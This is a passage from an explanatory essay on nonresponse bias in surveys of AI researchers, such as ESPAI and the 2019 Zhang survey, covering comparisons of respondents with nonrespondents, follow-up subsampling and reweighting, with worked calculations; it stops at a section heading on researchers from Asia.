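Survey organisers can use AI researchers' public records, such as staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and Google Scholar citation counts, to check whether people who never replied resemble those who did. ESPAI's organisers compared the two groups in 2016 and 2023, and Zhang and colleagues did so for their 2019 survey.

### How the comparison works

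The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of respondents and a random sample of nonrespondents.
2. Look up the same public traits for everyone in both samples.
3. Compare how common each trait is in the two samples.
4. Among the respondents, check whether people with the trait gave different answers from people without it.

The fourth step is necessary because an imbalance causes bias only if the trait goes with a different opinion. If people with a given trait hold the same views whether or not they respond, then

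bias from the trait = (share of respondents with it − share of everyone invited with it) × difference in opinion

The difference in opinion is the average answer of people with the trait minus the average answer of everyone else. Suppose that 20% of respondents work in industry, compared with 30% of everyone invited, and that industry researchers' answers average 10 points lower than other people's. The survey's average is then one point too high.

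Samples of a few hundred people can reveal only fairly large differences between respondents and nonrespondents. The 2023 check compared 369 respondents with 589 nonrespondents, so the difference between the shares of each group with a given trait has a standard error of up to 3.3 percentage points. For a common trait, a gap of less than about 6.5 points could easily be chance.

### The 2023 check

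Grace and colleagues compared their two samples on gender, region, the year people started their PhD, number of citations, and whether they worked in industry or academia. They describe the data as their "best guesses" from public sources. They published four results:

- People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents.
- Women were 66% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents.
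- The response rate of authors with 1,000 or more citations was 69% of the base rate, meaning the response rate of everyone contacted.
- The response rate of people in Asia was 84% of the base rate.

They gave no figure for PhD start year, but they called the industry gap the most substantial difference they found, so the gap in start years was presumably smaller.

The first two results are a different kind of ratio from the last two. The figures for industry and women compare a group's share of one sample with its share of the other. The figures for citations and Asia compare response rates. To put them on the same scale, let r be the overall response rate, a the group's share of respondents and b its share of nonrespondents. Then

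group's response rate = r × a / [r × a + (1 − r) × b]

The numerator is the proportion of all invited people who belong to the group and responded, and the denominator is the proportion who belong to the group, whether or not they responded.

If b is 30% for industry, then a, the share among respondents, is 61% of that, or 18.3%. With an overall response rate of 15%, industry respondents make up 2.7% of everyone invited, and industry nonrespondents make up 25.5%. The industry response rate is therefore 2.7 / 28.2, or about 10%. The same calculation gives about 17% for everyone else.

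The 10% does not depend on the assumed 30%, because a is 61% of b and b therefore cancels out. The other figure would be 16% if industry researchers made up 20% of nonrespondents, and 18% if they made up 40%.

Pooling the two samples would overstate these rates, because respondents make up 39% of the 958 people looked up but only 15% of the people contacted. Industry's response rate, for example, would come out at about 28%.

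| Group | As common among respondents as among nonrespondents | As likely to respond as the base rate | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% (published) | 65% | 10% |
| Women | 66% (published) | 70% | 10% |
| Authors with 1,000 or more citations | 65% | 69% (published) | 10% |
| People in Asia | 82% | 84% (published) | 13% |

On a common scale, the first three groups are nearly the same. AI Impacts describes the 66% for women as a share of the base rate, which conflicts with the paper. The discrepancy hardly matters, because women's response rate would be 9.9% by AI Impacts' description and 10.4% by the paper's.

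The ratios are imprecise. Women made up only around one in ten people in either sample. If they were 11% of nonrespondents, the 95% confidence interval around the 66% would run from about 43% to 101%, so women may have been nearly as willing to respond as men. The industry gap is harder to attribute to chance, because the interval for its ratio would run from about 48% to 78%, again assuming that 30% of nonrespondents worked in industry.

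A low response rate in industry could reflect outdated email addresses rather than unwillingness to take part. Many researchers publish under a university email address as doctoral students and then join a company. An invitation sent to the old address might go unread without bouncing. The organisers could test this by comparing response rates between people whose address matched their current employer and people whose address did not.

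The survey team could also make some comparisons without looking anybody up. The invitation list already contains everyone's publication venue, and the ending of an email address often distinguishes a university from a company. This information is available for all 18,459 people with working addresses, so the sampling error would be much smaller.

### Whether senior researchers were less worried

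Senior researchers are often busy, so a survey may miss many of them. To check whether this would matter, Grace and colleagues calculated how many respondents at each level of seniority gave extremely bad outcomes from HLMI at least a 5% chance.

| Respondents | Share giving extremely bad outcomes at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All | 57.8% |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
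| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| 5 or more years in current field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years in current field | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years in current field | 48.0% |

The groups overlap, since someone with 10,000 citations also counts in the two rows above.

Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect, which fits the citation figures. Authors with over 1,000 citations responded less often than others, but 59.0% of those who responded gave an answer of at least 5%, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. If the highly cited authors who did not respond had similar views, their absence made almost no difference to the result.

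The figures for time in the field are less reassuring, because the share who gave at least 5% falls steadily with experience. Among people with 20 or more years, it is below half, so that group's median is below 5%. The groups also overlap, which hides part of the contrast. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so the "5 or more" row covers roughly half of respondents. For the total to be 57.8%, about 61% of the other half must have given at least 5%. If experienced researchers were also less likely to respond, the survey overstated concern a little. But Grace and colleagues published no response rates by time in the field, and they could not easily have found out how long nonrespondents had worked in their fields.

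Citations and time in the field also seem to be related to worry in opposite ways. Respondents with at least 100 citations were more worried than average, which suggests that the least-cited were less worried. But newcomers to a field were more worried. Either citations and time in the field measure different things or some of these differences are noise.

Noise is quite likely, because the citation figures probably come from a small sample. In a separate analysis of when respondents expected HLMI, Grace and colleagues divided 229 people into four groups by citation count. That is 62% of the 369 respondents they looked up, and they also used HLMI answers from 62% of all respondents, so they evidently had citation counts only for the 369. If 100 of the 369 had at least 1,000 citations, the 95% confidence interval around the 59.0% would run from 49% to 69%. The group with 10,000 or more could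 be only 16 people, since nine out of 16 would produce the published 56.3%.

Most traits had no statistically significant association with respondents' answers. Neither citations nor time in the field significantly affected forecasts of when HLMI will arrive, but each quarter of the sample had around 50 or 60 people, so only a large effect would have been detectable.

### Sector, region and gender

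For sector and region, Grace and colleagues published medians instead of shares.

| Respondents | Median for extremely good outcomes | Median for extremely bad outcomes | Median on the extinction questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| In industry | 12.75% | 5% | 5% |
| In academia | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Undergraduate degree in Asia | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Undergraduate degree in North America | 10% | 5% | 5% |

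Respondents who took their first degree in Europe also had a median of 5% on the extinction questions.

The equal medians for industry and academia are mildly reassuring about the largest imbalance in the check, but the two groups could still differ. For example, both medians could be 5% if 51% of industry researchers and 65% of academics gave at least 5%. The shortage of industry researchers would then raise the overall share giving at least 5% by about 1.4 points, again using the assumed 30%. The shares giving at least 5% and at least 10% in each sector would be more useful than the medians, and anyone could calculate them from the anonymised answers if those include each person's sector.

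Region is more complicated because the response check and the opinion figures may define it differently. Grace and colleagues report that "people in Asia" were less likely to respond, which appears to mean people who are there now. The opinion figures group respondents by where they studied as undergraduates. A researcher who took a first degree in Beijing and works in California would then be counted under North America in the response check and under Asia in the opinion figures. Many researchers have moved like this. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 43% of the nonrespondents had an undergraduate degree from Asia, but only 12% worked there.

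AI Impacts treats the 84% as the response rate of people who studied in Asia as undergraduates. It argues that, since these people expect HLMI sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction, an unbiased survey would find AI "to be sooner and more risky". The argument about timing is fairly strong if the 84% refers to undergraduate region, because respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and earlier surveys found gaps in the same direction.

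The argument about risk is weaker. On the question about long-run outcomes, respondents who had studied in Asia gave the same median for extremely bad outcomes as those who had studied in North America. Their median was lower for "on balance bad" outcomes (10% versus 15%) and higher for extremely good ones. Including more of them might therefore have raised the extinction figures while making the overall outlook slightly more optimistic. If the 84% refers to where people live now, the published figures don't show whether people with Asian undergraduate degrees were underrepresented.

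Women made up a smaller share of respondents than of nonrespondents, and Grace and colleagues found that women generally expected less extreme results. A shortage of women would therefore make the survey's answers slightly too extreme in both directions, good and bad. If women were 11% of nonrespondents and 7% of respondents, their share of respondents would be about three points below their share of everyone invited. Even if women were 20 points less likely than men to give extremely bad outcomes a 10% chance, the share of all respondents who did so would be too high by only about 0.6 points.

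Publication venue made little difference to most forecasts. Forecasts for HLMI differed by about three months between authors from NeurIPS and ICML and authors from the four added venues. Forecasts for the full automation of labour differed by about six years, but respondents on average put that event more than 90 years away. The published comparison covers only the timing of milestones and gives no figures by venue for extinction or other bad outcomes.

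### The 2016 and 2019 surveys

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* describes the first of these checks, which was done for the 2016 survey. The survey's organisers gathered public data on 406 respondents and a random sample of 399 nonrespondents, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. However, the paper reports only 352 responses to the survey and does not explain the discrepancy. The other 54 might be people who opened the survey but did not answer enough to count.

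The 2016 organisers also tested whether these traits predicted when respondents expected HLMI. Undergraduate region strongly predicted the answer, with respondents from Asia expecting HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74, but citations and seniority did not. For that question, balance on region therefore mattered much more than balance on citations. Missing most of the Asian researchers would have made the survey's forecasts much later, while missing the most-cited authors might have barely changed them.

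For the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues compared all 524 respondents with a random sample of 446 nonrespondents. They measured productivity partly by the h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each.

| Trait | Respondents | Nonrespondents |
|---|---|---|
| Work in academia | 80% | 68% |
| Work in industry | 35% | 36% |
| Currently PhD students | 33% | 20% |
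| Mean h-index | 14.4 | 19.7 |
| Men | 91% | 89% |
| Undergraduate degree in Asia | 39% | 43% |
| Work in Asia | 12% | 12% |

Of the differences in the table, only those in academia, PhD student status and h-index were statistically significant. When Zhang and colleagues put all the traits into one regression, only academia and h-index remained significant. PhD students probably responded more often because they are in academia and have not published much yet.

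Both surveys may have underrepresented people who work for a company and have no university job. In the 2023 check, people in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, whereas here they were about equally common in both groups. However, the categories here overlap. The respondents' shares for academia and industry add up to 115%, so at least 15% of respondents worked in both, while the nonrespondents' shares add up to 104%. People with no academic post made up 20% of respondents and 32% of nonrespondents, so they were 63% as common among respondents, close to the 2023 figure for industry. A proper comparison would require knowing how Grace and colleagues classified people with two affiliations.

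Their 2019 data show why both halves of the procedure matter. Respondents and nonrespondents differed in sector, but sector hardly predicted opinion. When Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was to make AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values, academics averaged 2.36 on a scale from 0 to 3 and people in industry 2.38. Gender did predict opinion, with men rating the importance of 13 issues in AI governance about 0.28 points lower than other respondents did. But men were almost equally common among respondents and nonrespondents, so gender also caused little bias. Zhang and colleagues concluded that they saw no "concerning levels of response bias", which is reasonable for the traits they measured.

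Missing data makes the comparison a little less certain. Zhang and colleagues could not find citation records for 17% of people or the region of undergraduate study for 15%. If the people without a Google Scholar page were mostly students, the average h-index would be too high in both groups, and the gap between them could be too large or too small.

The largest imbalance in any of these surveys appeared in 2019, when Zhang and colleagues recontacted the 352 people who had answered in 2016, and 84 replied. Of those who replied, 14% had an undergraduate degree from Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply. That implies response rates of about 13% for people with an undergraduate degree from Asia and 28% for everyone else. The difference is over three standard errors, although none of the traits compared was significant in a regression that included them all.

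This imbalance could matter, because undergraduate region again strongly predicted forecasts. Among the people newly contacted in 2019, those who had studied in Asia expected human-level machine intelligence in about half the time that those who had studied in North America did. The repeat respondents therefore probably gave later dates than the full 2016 group would have. Their median date moved from 2062 to 2076 between the surveys. The shortage of Asian researchers can't have caused that change by itself, since Zhang and colleagues compared the same 49 people both times, but the missing researchers might have changed their forecasts differently.

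The UCL team does not seem to have made a comparison of this kind. AI Impacts criticises the UCL survey for not appearing to report any effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias. This is a little harsh on reducing bias, since UCL did send reminders. The apparent failure to measure it is a real weakness, particularly because UCL had a lower response rate than ESPAI. The team invited people who had written public papers, so it could have looked up a few hundred nonrespondents in the same way.

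### Why a balanced sample can still be biased

Survey respondents can match the invited population on every publicly known trait and still badly misrepresent its opinions. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried and respond six times as often as the rest. Suppose half of each group work in industry and sector does not affect who responds.

| | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
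| Worried people invited | 100 | 100 |
| Worried people who answer | 45 | 45 |
| Unworried people invited | 400 | 400 |
| Unworried people who answer | 30 | 30 |

Industry researchers make up half of both the 150 respondents and the 850 nonrespondents, so the check shows no imbalance. But 60% of respondents are worried, compared with 20% of everyone invited. The check fails because sector and worry are unrelated in this example, so response rates by sector don't show whether worried researchers were more likely to respond.

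Real traits may not be much more informative. In the published figures on seniority, time in the field showed the clearest pattern, but it was weak, and the 2023 check did not compare respondents and nonrespondents on it. About 54% of people with at least five years' experience gave at least a 5% chance, compared with roughly 61% of people with less. Splitting respondents in half this way explains about 0.5% of the variance in that answer (variance is the usual statistical measure of how much people differ). Even if respondents and nonrespondents matched perfectly on experience, the other 99.5% of the variance would remain unchecked.

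If the measured traits barely predict opinion, as Grace and colleagues mostly found, the imbalances in those traits can't have biased the results much. But for the same reason, balance on them would have been only weak evidence against bias. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* rules out large bias from the traits its organisers measured, but not from those they didn't. AI Impacts calls its comparison "heuristic evidence of small amounts of bias". It is good evidence that missing senior people or people in industry did not skew the results, provided that those who responded are typical of their groups. It does not show whether worried researchers were more likely to respond than sceptical ones with the same job and the same number of citations.

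A better check would use public traits that are closely related to opinion. In 2023, before the survey went out, many researchers signed one or both of two open letters about AI, the Future of Life Institute's call to pause giant AI experiments and the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk. The organisers could match the lists of signatories against everyone they invited. If signatories made up 3% of respondents and 1% of nonrespondents, they would have responded at a rate of about 35%, compared with 15% for everyone else. That would be direct evidence of selection by worry, at least among people worried enough to sign. (Signing a letter also takes some willingness to respond to requests, so part of the gap could reflect that.)

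Outsiders could attempt a rough version of this comparison, because Grace and colleagues thank by name the hundreds of respondents who agreed to be identified, and the conferences publish their author lists. Those respondents may be unusually public about their opinions, however, so the organisers' full list would allow a fairer comparison.

Public sceptics would be harder to find, because no comparable letter collected the names of researchers who think the risk is negligible. Organisers could search essays, interviews and social media posts, but most sceptics have probably never written about the subject. A comparison based on public statements would therefore be better at detecting a surplus of worried researchers among respondents than a shortage of quiet sceptics.

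## Going back to the people who did not answer

Public records show where a researcher works and how many citations their papers have, but not what probability they would give to human extinction. To learn that, survey organisers have to go back to people who ignored the survey and get some of them to answer. This is the only check that observes nonrespondents' opinions, so it can estimate N, the nonrespondents' average in the bias formula m × (R − N). AI Impacts wrote to nonrespondents in 2024, but it asked why they hadn't taken part, not what they would have answered.

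### A random subsample, pursued hard

Pursuing all 15,681 nonrespondents to the 2023 ESPAI with phone calls and personal letters would cost far too much. Hansen and Hurwitz proposed a cheaper method for postal surveys in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (1946, reprinted 2004). The organisers send everyone a cheap questionnaire. They then draw a random subsample of the people who don't reply and pursue only those, by whatever expensive means will get an answer, such as a visit from an interviewer.

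Official surveys have used subsampling of nonrespondents on a large scale. According to NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, the American Community Survey mailed its questionnaires in the first month, telephoned in the second, and then selected a subsample of the households that had still not answered. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes two rounds of the Canadian Social Survey that limited telephone follow-up to a random subsample.

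Let F be the average answer in the subsample. If everyone in it answers, F is an unbiased estimate of N, and

estimated T = (1 − m) × R + m × F

Suppose AI Impacts had sampled 400 of its 2023 nonrespondents, got answers from all of them, and found that 100 (25%) gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Among the original respondents, 38% did. Weighting the two groups by their shares of everyone invited, the overall estimate would be 0.15 × 38% + 0.85 × 25%, or 27%. Each of the 400 would represent about 39 nonrespondents.

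The weights are essential. If AI Impacts had added the 400 follow-up answers to its 2,778 without weighting them, the result would have been 36%, because the follow-up would have supplied an eighth of the answers while representing 85% of the people.

The estimate of 27% would have a 95% margin of error of about 3.6 points, since it depends mostly on 400 people. Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel (2018), in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, warn that this extra sampling error can cancel out the gain from reducing the bias. In the example, the follow-up is worthwhile because the original figure was 11 points too high. If it had been only two points too high, the follow-up estimate would typically have been about as far from the truth as the original.

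Choosing the subsample at random also stops organisers from favouring the people who are easiest to persuade. Thompson and colleagues write that organisers who pursue everybody may concentrate on "quick wins", mild refusers who resemble the people who have already answered. That would explain why extra effort sometimes changes a survey's results so little.

Some nonrespondents outside the subsample may reply late. Strictly, the organisers should discard those replies, because the subsample already represents the people who sent them. Thompson and colleagues say that many survey managers find this "extremely distasteful", so they keep the late replies, accept a little bias, and draw the subsample late enough that few such replies arrive. ESPAI could avoid the problem by drawing its subsample after the survey has closed.

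### When some people ignore the follow-up too

Some of the subsample will not answer either. Statisticians call these people the hard core. Let q be the share of the subsample who answer, F their average, and H the average that the hard core would have given. If the organisers use F for all nonrespondents, then

remaining bias = m × (1 − q) × (F − H)

Suppose that only 200 of the 400 answer, that 30% of them give extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, and that 20% of the hard core would have given the same answer. The true figure is still 25% for nonrespondents and 27% for everyone invited. The estimate is 0.15 × 38 + 0.85 × 30, or 31%, which is four points too high. Without the follow-up, it would have been 11 points too high. If only a tenth of the subsample had answered, the same ten-point gap between those who answered and the hard core would have left a bias of nearly eight points.

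The usual remedy is to assume that, within groups such as industries, the people who answer the follow-up are like those who don't. Rao (1986), in *Ratio estimation with subsampling the nonrespondents*, suggested estimators for surveys with a hard core of people who never respond. Ratio estimators rely on a second trait closely related to the answers. They would help little with ESPAI's extinction questions, because the traits its organisers know about nonrespondents barely predict opinion.

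Researchers can sometimes get answers from most of the nonrespondents they pursue. Armstrong and Overton (1977), in *Estimating Nonresponse Bias in Mail Surveys*, mention a researcher named Reid who pursued 9% of his nonrespondents and got answers from 95% of that group. AI researchers who have ignored six emails and an offer of $50 would probably be harder to persuade than the people Reid pursued.

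### The Müller and Bostrom poll

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried a follow-up of this kind with AI experts in 2012 and 2013. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* describes their short questionnaire, which they sent to 549 people in four groups. They asked for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and how good or bad the long-run result would be. They defined HLMI less strictly than ESPAI does, as a machine that can do most occupations at least as well as an ordinary person.

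| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference, 2011 | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| Two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence and its risks, 2012 | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
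| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

Müller had organised the philosophy conference, and he and Bostrom had hosted the Oxford ones, so people in those groups knew who was writing to them. Müller and Bostrom think this explains those groups' higher response rates. Knowing the sender probably helped, but the groups also differed in other ways. The Oxford participants had travelled to a meeting on the subject and heard about the poll in person ten days earlier, while the Greek researchers got a message through a mailing list.

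The groups with the highest response rates also gave the highest probabilities of catastrophe. The overall figure of 18% therefore overrepresents the views of people who attended the Oxford conferences. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would give about 12%.

Müller and Bostrom's letter to the most-cited authors made its subject clear by naming Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. It asked people to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". Hubert Dreyfus, who knew the organisers because he had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, still replied that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire" and called even formulating it a waste of time.

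Müller and Bostrom worried that other people who thought HLMI was unlikely or a confused idea had not answered for similar reasons. They randomly picked 11 nonrespondents from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, about a quarter of the nonrespondents in each group. They left out the Oxford group because it seemed biased in the opposite direction, and the Greek group because they had no record of who had answered. They wrote to the 28 people personally and explained that a reply would help them understand bias. One person from the philosophy conference and two of the most-cited authors answered.

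Müller and Bostrom report how far these answers were from each group's mean and median, which lets us work out the forecasts. The two most-cited authors gave average dates of 2015 for a 10% chance, 2025 for a 50% chance and 2030 for a 90% chance. The medians for their group were 2024, 2050 and 2070, so the two were much more optimistic about progress than their colleagues. The person from the philosophy conference gave 2031 for a 10% chance and the late 2240s for a 90% chance. The date for a 50% chance is unclear, because the published difference from the mean implies 2083 and the difference from the median implies 2103.

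We can't infer anything about the other nonrespondents from these three forecasts. The most-cited authors' mean date for a 50% chance was 2072. Hansen and Hurwitz's method would give the two late replies the weight of all 71 nonrespondents and move the mean to 2039, but individual answers in this group had a standard deviation of 110 years, so the margin of error would be more than a century either way. And 25 of the 28 people still hadn't answered, probably including anyone who felt as strongly as Dreyfus.

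A sceptic could even have replied without affecting the comparison, because Müller and Bostrom left answers of "never" out of their averages. Seven people gave that answer for the 50% chance. Müller and Bostrom found "no support" for the worry that nonrespondents expected HLMI later, but three replies could hardly have provided any, and they accept that their sample was too small for a confident judgement.

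### Comparing early and late respondents

A much easier check uses people who answered only after several reminders. They would have been nonrespondents if the organisers had stopped writing sooner, so they may resemble the people who never answer. Clarsen, Skogen and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the continuum of resistance model in the digital age*, trace the idea to a 1939 proposal by Pace. It is now called the continuum of resistance because it assumes that people differ only in how much persuading they need to respond.

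Suppose 42% of the early half of ESPAI's respondents had given extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, and 34% of the late half had. If nonrespondents were like the late half, the figure for everyone invited would be about 35%, compared with 38% among respondents. It would be lower still if the decline continued among people who were even harder to reach. Armstrong and Overton report that many researchers thought such estimates could not be valid, although a reanalysis by Filion found that extrapolating had helped. Armstrong and Overton also point out that estimation is the only option left for a survey carried out some time ago.

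Surveys of hospital patients mostly support the idea. *It takes patience and persistence to get negative feedback about patients' experiences* describes work by Perneger and colleagues, who found that early respondents reported fewer problems with their care than late respondents or nonrespondents. In a Norwegian survey of 10,912 patients, those who took longer to reply were less satisfied on five of six scales.

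Clarsen and colleagues found little difference in health and behaviour between early and late respondents to an online survey of 38,458 people in the Norwegian county of Hordaland, where 41.5% responded. They compared people who answered within a week, those who answered after one reminder and those who answered after two. Late respondents, like nonrespondents, were somewhat younger and more often male. But across ten health and behaviour measures, the largest gap between any two groups was 2.6 percentage points, for weekly drinking.

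The Norwegian survey may still have been biased. About 52% of its respondents had been to university, compared with 35% of the county's residents, but early and late respondents differed only slightly in education, so comparing them revealed little of this gap. An earlier health survey in the same county had found substantially more illness among nonrespondents. Clarsen and colleagues think it unlikely that nonrespondents to their own survey were as healthy as respondents, so the comparison probably missed a real bias.

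The result can also differ between questions in the same survey. *Assessing nonresponse bias in a 30-year study*, which covers American veterans of the Gulf War era, reports that the odds of smoking daily were 1.87 times as high among late respondents as among early ones. The odds of post-traumatic stress disorder were almost the same in the two groups, with a ratio of 1.02.

Late respondents should resemble nonrespondents when the same obstacle delays some people and stops others altogether. For example, a researcher who was too busy to answer until the fourth reminder may well be like one who was too busy to answer at all. But we can learn little from that researcher about people with other reasons for not answering, such as Thomas Dietterich, who read the 2023 questions and objected to them, or people whose spam filters caught every email. Finding no difference between early and late respondents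 is therefore only weak evidence against nonresponse bias, though finding one is a useful warning.

Nobody seems to have published this comparison for any ESPAI wave. Grace and colleagues do not include it among their checks for 2023, and AI Impacts does not mention it in its defence of the survey's methods. AI Impacts could make the comparison in an afternoon. Outsiders could also make it if the anonymised answers that AI Impacts has published from 2022 and 2023 include the date of each response, which survey software normally records but organisers often remove to protect people's identities.

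With about 2,700 answers split evenly into early and late, a gap of four percentage points or more in the share giving at least 10% would be hard to attribute to chance. But the 2023 survey was so short that even the last respondents hadn't delayed for long. The 2022 survey is smaller but better suited to the comparison, because it stayed open much longer and about half of its respondents answered only after further emails.

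The 2023 payment trial also contains a small follow-up of nonrespondents. The organisers later extended the $50 offer to the unpaid group, and anyone in that group who responded only after the offer had already ignored an unpaid request. If 80 people answered before the offer and 70 after it, the difference between the two groups would have a margin of error of about 16 points, so only a very large gap would be detectable. The comparison would still be worth making because it would take little effort.

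### A follow-up for a survey the size of ESPAI

AI Impacts could have started a proper follow-up of nonrespondents to the 2023 ESPAI on October 25, the day after the survey closed. It had already shuffled its address list, so the first few hundred nonrespondents after the two trial groups would have been a random subsample.

The form should have only two questions. One would be ESPAI's main extinction question in its original wording, so that the answers can be compared. The other would ask how much thought the person had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which would show whether the survey had missed people with little interest in the subject. Answering both would take a minute or two.

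These people have already turned down $50, so the organisers might offer $100, but Grace's experience with that amount was discouraging, and money alone may not be enough. A personal email from someone in the same subfield, a search for a current address, or a phone call to the person's office might do more. The organisers could do this for 500 people but not for 15,681.

The table compares four designs using assumed response rates. The margin of error is for a result of around 40%. The last column is based on an assumed difference of ten percentage points between the people who answer the follow-up and those who still do not answer.

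| People pursued | Follow-up response rate | Answers | Payments at $100 each | Margin of error | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20% | 400 | $40,000 | 4.1 points | 6.8 points |
| 1,000 | 40% | 400 | $40,000 | 4.1 points | 5.1 points |
| 500 | 80% | 400 | $40,000 | 4.1 points | 1.7 points |
| 250 | 80% | 200 | $20,000 | 5.8 points | 1.7 points |

The first three designs produce the same number of answers for the same payments, but the possible bias is much smaller with the smaller subsamples. Following up successfully with even 250 people would be better than making a half-hearted attempt to reach 2,000. With 400 answers, the organisers could also detect a difference of about 5.5 points or more between respondents and nonrespondents on the extinction question.

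A response rate of 80% is optimistic. Müller and Bostrom got 11% with personal emails and, apparently, no payment. At that rate, following up with 500 people would produce 55 answers and a margin of error of 11 points, which would hardly justify the effort. The organisers should try their approach on 50 people first, and change it if only a few reply.

The short form could itself affect people's answers. ESPAI's respondents reached the extinction question after about a quarter of an hour of other questions about AI, whereas people in the follow-up would not have answered those questions first. If the two groups gave different answers, the earlier questions could be the cause, rather than a difference in opinion. In a future wave, the organisers could measure this effect by moving the two questions to the start of the full survey for a random share of respondents.

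Paying latecomers twice as much may also seem unfair to people who answered promptly, and could teach researchers to wait for a better offer. The incentive to wait would be weak, though, because with 500 places for 15,681 nonrespondents, someone who ignored the original $50 would have about a 3% chance of being offered the $100.

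## Reweighting the answers to match the people invited

Survey organisers can also correct for nonresponse by weighting the answers they already have. Weighting means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the people invited on known traits. If highly cited researchers were less likely to respond, for example, each one who did can count for more. Grace and colleagues report no weighted results for the 2023 ESPAI, but they published enough to estimate roughly how much weighting would change the results.

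### Three ways to calculate the weights

The simplest method is post-stratification, which has four steps:

1. Divide everyone invited into cells by one or more traits, such as academics and industry researchers.
2. Work out each cell's share of the people invited and its share of the respondents.
3. Give every respondent in a cell a weight equal to the first share divided by the second.
4. Calculate the results with each answer multiplied by its weight.

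For an average, this is the same as taking the respondents' average in each cell and weighting it by that cell's share of the people invited.

Post-stratification needs enough respondents in every cell, which is harder to achieve when weighting on several traits. Grace and colleagues looked up 369 respondents. If 7% were women and 18% worked in industry, only about five would be women in industry, and their answers would be a poor guide to the views of all women in industry.

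Raking avoids this problem because it needs only the total for each trait, not for every combination of traits. Suppose 1,000 people respond, and the people invited are 28% industry researchers and 10% women. The organisers adjust the weights so that industry researchers count as 280 of the 1,000 responses, then adjust them again so that women count as 100, and repeat both steps until both totals match.

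| | Respondents | After matching sector | After matching gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men in academia | 750 | 659 | 642 |
| Women in academia | 70 | 61 | 80 |
| Men in industry | 170 | 264 | 258 |
| Women in industry | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| Share in industry | 18% | 28% | 27.8% |
| Share of women | 8% | 7.7% | 10% |

Matching gender slightly disturbs the match on sector, but a second round brings both to within a tenth of a point of their targets.

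In inverse-propensity weighting, the organisers fit a model, usually a logistic regression, that estimates each person's probability of responding from known traits. They then weight each respondent by one divided by that probability, so someone with a 20% chance of responding counts as five people. With a single trait, this gives the same relative weights as post-stratification. With many traits, the results depend on the model, and Flores Cervantes and Brick (2016), in *Nonresponse adjustments with misspecified models in stratified designs*, warn that the models used in practice are misspecified. For instance, a model could miss that seniority lowers response in industry but not in universities.

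All three methods assume that people with the same known traits hold the same views on average, whether or not they responded. Raking and inverse-propensity weighting also need their simpler models of who responds to be about right. Statisticians call such data "missing at random". The name is slightly misleading because response can depend heavily on the traits used for weighting, as long as it doesn't depend on opinion among people who share those traits.

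If that assumption fails, some bias remains. It equals the gap between respondents and everyone invited in each cell, averaged across cells in proportion to each cell's share of the people invited. For example, if measured concern were eight points too high in both academia and industry, the weighted result would also be eight points too high.

### Restoring highly cited authors, industry researchers and women

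Citation count is the best trait for a worked example because Grace and colleagues published both the relative response rate of authors with at least 1,000 citations (69% of the base rate) and the share of them who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. They did not publish what share of the people invited had that many citations, so the 30% below is an assumption.

| | 1,000 or more citations | Fewer than 1,000 |
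|---|---|---|
| Share of people invited | 30% (assumed) | 70% (assumed) |
| Share of respondents | 20.7% | 79.3% |
| Weight | 1.45 | 0.88 |
| Share giving at least 5% | 59.0% (published) | 57.5% |

The 20.7% is 69% of the assumed 30%, and the 57.5% is the share among less-cited respondents that makes the overall share 57.8%. The weighted share is 0.30 × 59.0 + 0.70 × 57.5, or about 57.9%, so weighting moves the result by roughly a tenth of a point. Repeating the calculation with any assumed share between 10% and 50% gives a result between 57.8% and 58.1%.

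For industry researchers, Grace and colleagues published only the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes, which was 5%. At least half of industry respondents must therefore have answered 5% or more, which limits how far weighting could lower the overall share of 57.8%. If we assume that industry researchers were 30% of nonrespondents, they were 18.3% of respondents and 28.2% of everyone invited. If exactly half of industry respondents answered 5% or more, 59.5% of the other respondents must have done so, and the weighted share would be 56.9%. The estimated shortage of industry researchers among respondents is uncertain, but at the low end of its confidence interval the weighted share would still be 56.6%.

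Weighting women's answers to match women's share of the people invited would lower the result only to 57.2%, even assuming that women made up 11% of nonrespondents and were 20 percentage points less likely than men to answer at least 5%.

If the three corrections were additive, the weighted share would be about 56%, so the claim that most respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance would still hold after weighting on these traits. It might not hold if researchers' opinions affected whether they responded, which these weights can't correct.

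### Restoring researchers from Asia

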